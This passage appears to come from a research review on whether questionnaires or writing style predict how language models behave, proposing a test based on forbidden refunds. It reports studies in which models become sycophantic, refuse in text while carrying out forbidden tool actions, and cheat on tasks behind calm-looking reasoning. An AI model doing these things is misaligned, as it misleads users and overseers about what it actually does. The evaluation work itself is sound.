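Other prompts have changed behaviour a great deal. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models to take on extreme personalities, then ran standard benchmarks. The prompt for low conscientiousness, which included "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely lazy", lowered GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score from 4.05 to about 1.1 out of 5. The table gives benchmark results averaged over several prompt wordings.

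| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer when challenged | 29% | 76% |
| Correct answers on common misconceptions | 80% | 67% |
| Correct answers on everyday morality | 69% | 55% |

Giving GPT-4.1 a disagreeable, careless and neurotic persona lowered its score on everyday morality by 26 percentage points, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 3. Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality affects safety largely independently of ability.

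Such prompts have strong effects, but it is less clear that personality explains them. The prompt for low conscientiousness also described the model as "extremely unsure", which is nearly an instruction to back down when challenged. A model playing a careless character may also give wrong answers because the role calls for them. The researchers count lower scores on a test of hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety, although a model that knows less about weapons would usually be considered less dangerous. Their summaries are also inconsistent about how much general knowledge declined. One reports a gap of 4 points on MMLU, and another reports about 15.

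The different results for sycophancy don't necessarily conflict. Fitz and colleagues changed the models' conscientiousness and then disputed their factual answers, while Han and colleagues changed agreeableness and used moral dilemmas. Both studies assigned personas to the models, though, so a company choosing between two models without personas can't assume that the one with the lower conscientiousness score will back down more often.

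### Whether style predicts conduct

The failure of questionnaires is not evidence that writing style would do better, because both could fail if a model's behaviour depends more on the situation than on any lasting tendency. Few studies seem to have directly tested whether a model's tone or way of arguing predicts its later behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found a link between stated plans and task success, but it concerns ability rather than personality, and the greater ability of newer models might explain much of the link.

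The nearest experiment changed models' writing style and measured the effect on their accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warmer models' error rates on questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

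Further tests ruled out some other explanations. Three models trained the same way on cold, concise replies mostly did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

This is evidence that warmth can make some conduct worse, but the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A single warmth score therefore couldn't serve as a measure of good behaviour in general. The effect may depend on what developers mean by warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their definition, and a model that learns to validate users' feelings may start to validate their mistakes. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects. Because the study compared versions of the same model, it doesn't show that the warmer of two unrelated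 models is less accurate.

Refusals allow a more direct test of whether careful language predicts careful behavior, because a refusal is about as careful as a reply can be. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in an ordinary chat, then made matching requests where the models could use tools, for instance to transfer money or change a student's grade. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

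| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

Every model was less likely to act on a request it had refused in chat than on one it hadn't, but refusal rates were a poor guide for comparing models. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, yet Qwen was more likely to act on a request it had refused than Llama was to act on one it hadn't. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom used tools. Whenever it did use one for a harmful request, the call was unsafe.

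Unlike the requests in the first setting, those in the second named specific tools, which could explain some of the gap. That difference can't explain the cases in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) where a model refused in its text while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool. All six models in the study did this at least sometimes, and 219 such cases remained across the six even when the system prompt stressed safety.

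A refusal is a response to a particular request, so it ought to predict conduct better than general warmth or frequent use of "perhaps". A calm tone may also be a poor predictor. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened a model's internal pattern of activity for desperation. The model cheated more on its tasks, but its reasoning sometimes still looked calm and methodical. When the researchers weakened a pattern for calm, the reasoning included outbursts in capital letters. Agitated writing may therefore be a useful warning, even if calm writing doesn't reliably indicate safety.

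### A fair head-to-head test

A fair comparison would use questionnaires and writing style to predict the same behaviour in the same models. The behaviour could be, for example, paying a refund that company policy forbids. A program can check whether the model sent the money, so how the model explains itself can't affect the result.

The questionnaire and the writing sample should also be equally related to the behaviour being predicted. If researchers wanted to predict how models handle refunds, a questionnaire about refunds would have an unfair advantage over a style score based on writing about holiday plans. They could avoid this by testing a general and a specific version of each method.

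| | General | Close to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Big Five agreeableness and conscientiousness | Stated intention to refuse refunds that policy forbids |
| Style | Warmth and certainty in holiday plans and code reviews | Warmth and certainty in replies to complaints where no refund is at stake |

Every model should answer the questions, write the samples and handle the refunds in separate conversations, because otherwise the questions could prime the behaviour, as they did for sycophancy. The system prompt and reasoning effort should stay the same throughout, and each method should use a similar number of replies. Scripted users would also help, because a model that happened to get friendlier customers could score higher on warmth just by copying them. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models adapt to the style of the text they are given,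 in many cases more than people do.

Researchers should choose the style features and predict the direction of each feature's link to refunds before they see the refunds. With 30 features to choose from, one or two would probably appear to predict the outcome by chance. They should also test any formula on models from developers whose models they didn't use to build it. Otherwise, the formula might work only by identifying each model's developer.

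A personality score also has to improve on the predictions a buyer could make from information that is easier to get, such as the model's release date, its general ability, or a small sample of the behaviour itself. If ten trial requests for forbidden refunds predict how the model handles the next thousand better than any questionnaire or style score does, the company has little reason to measure personality for this purpose.

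Such a test would need many models. Suppose that style really correlates with the outcome at 0.4 and the questionnaire at 0.1. Converted to *z*, these correlations differ by 0.323. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the two scores are nearly unrelated to each other, the number of independent models required is about:

2 × (2.8 / 0.323)² + 3 = 153

With 25 models, the same chance would require a much larger difference, such as correlations of 0.74 and 0.1. Models from one developer are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

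Without such a test, the company has little reason to trust an agent just because it writes "I've checked the policy carefully, and I'm so sorry for the trouble." The company could check the agent's tool calls to see whether it opened the policy and whether it then paid the refund anyway.
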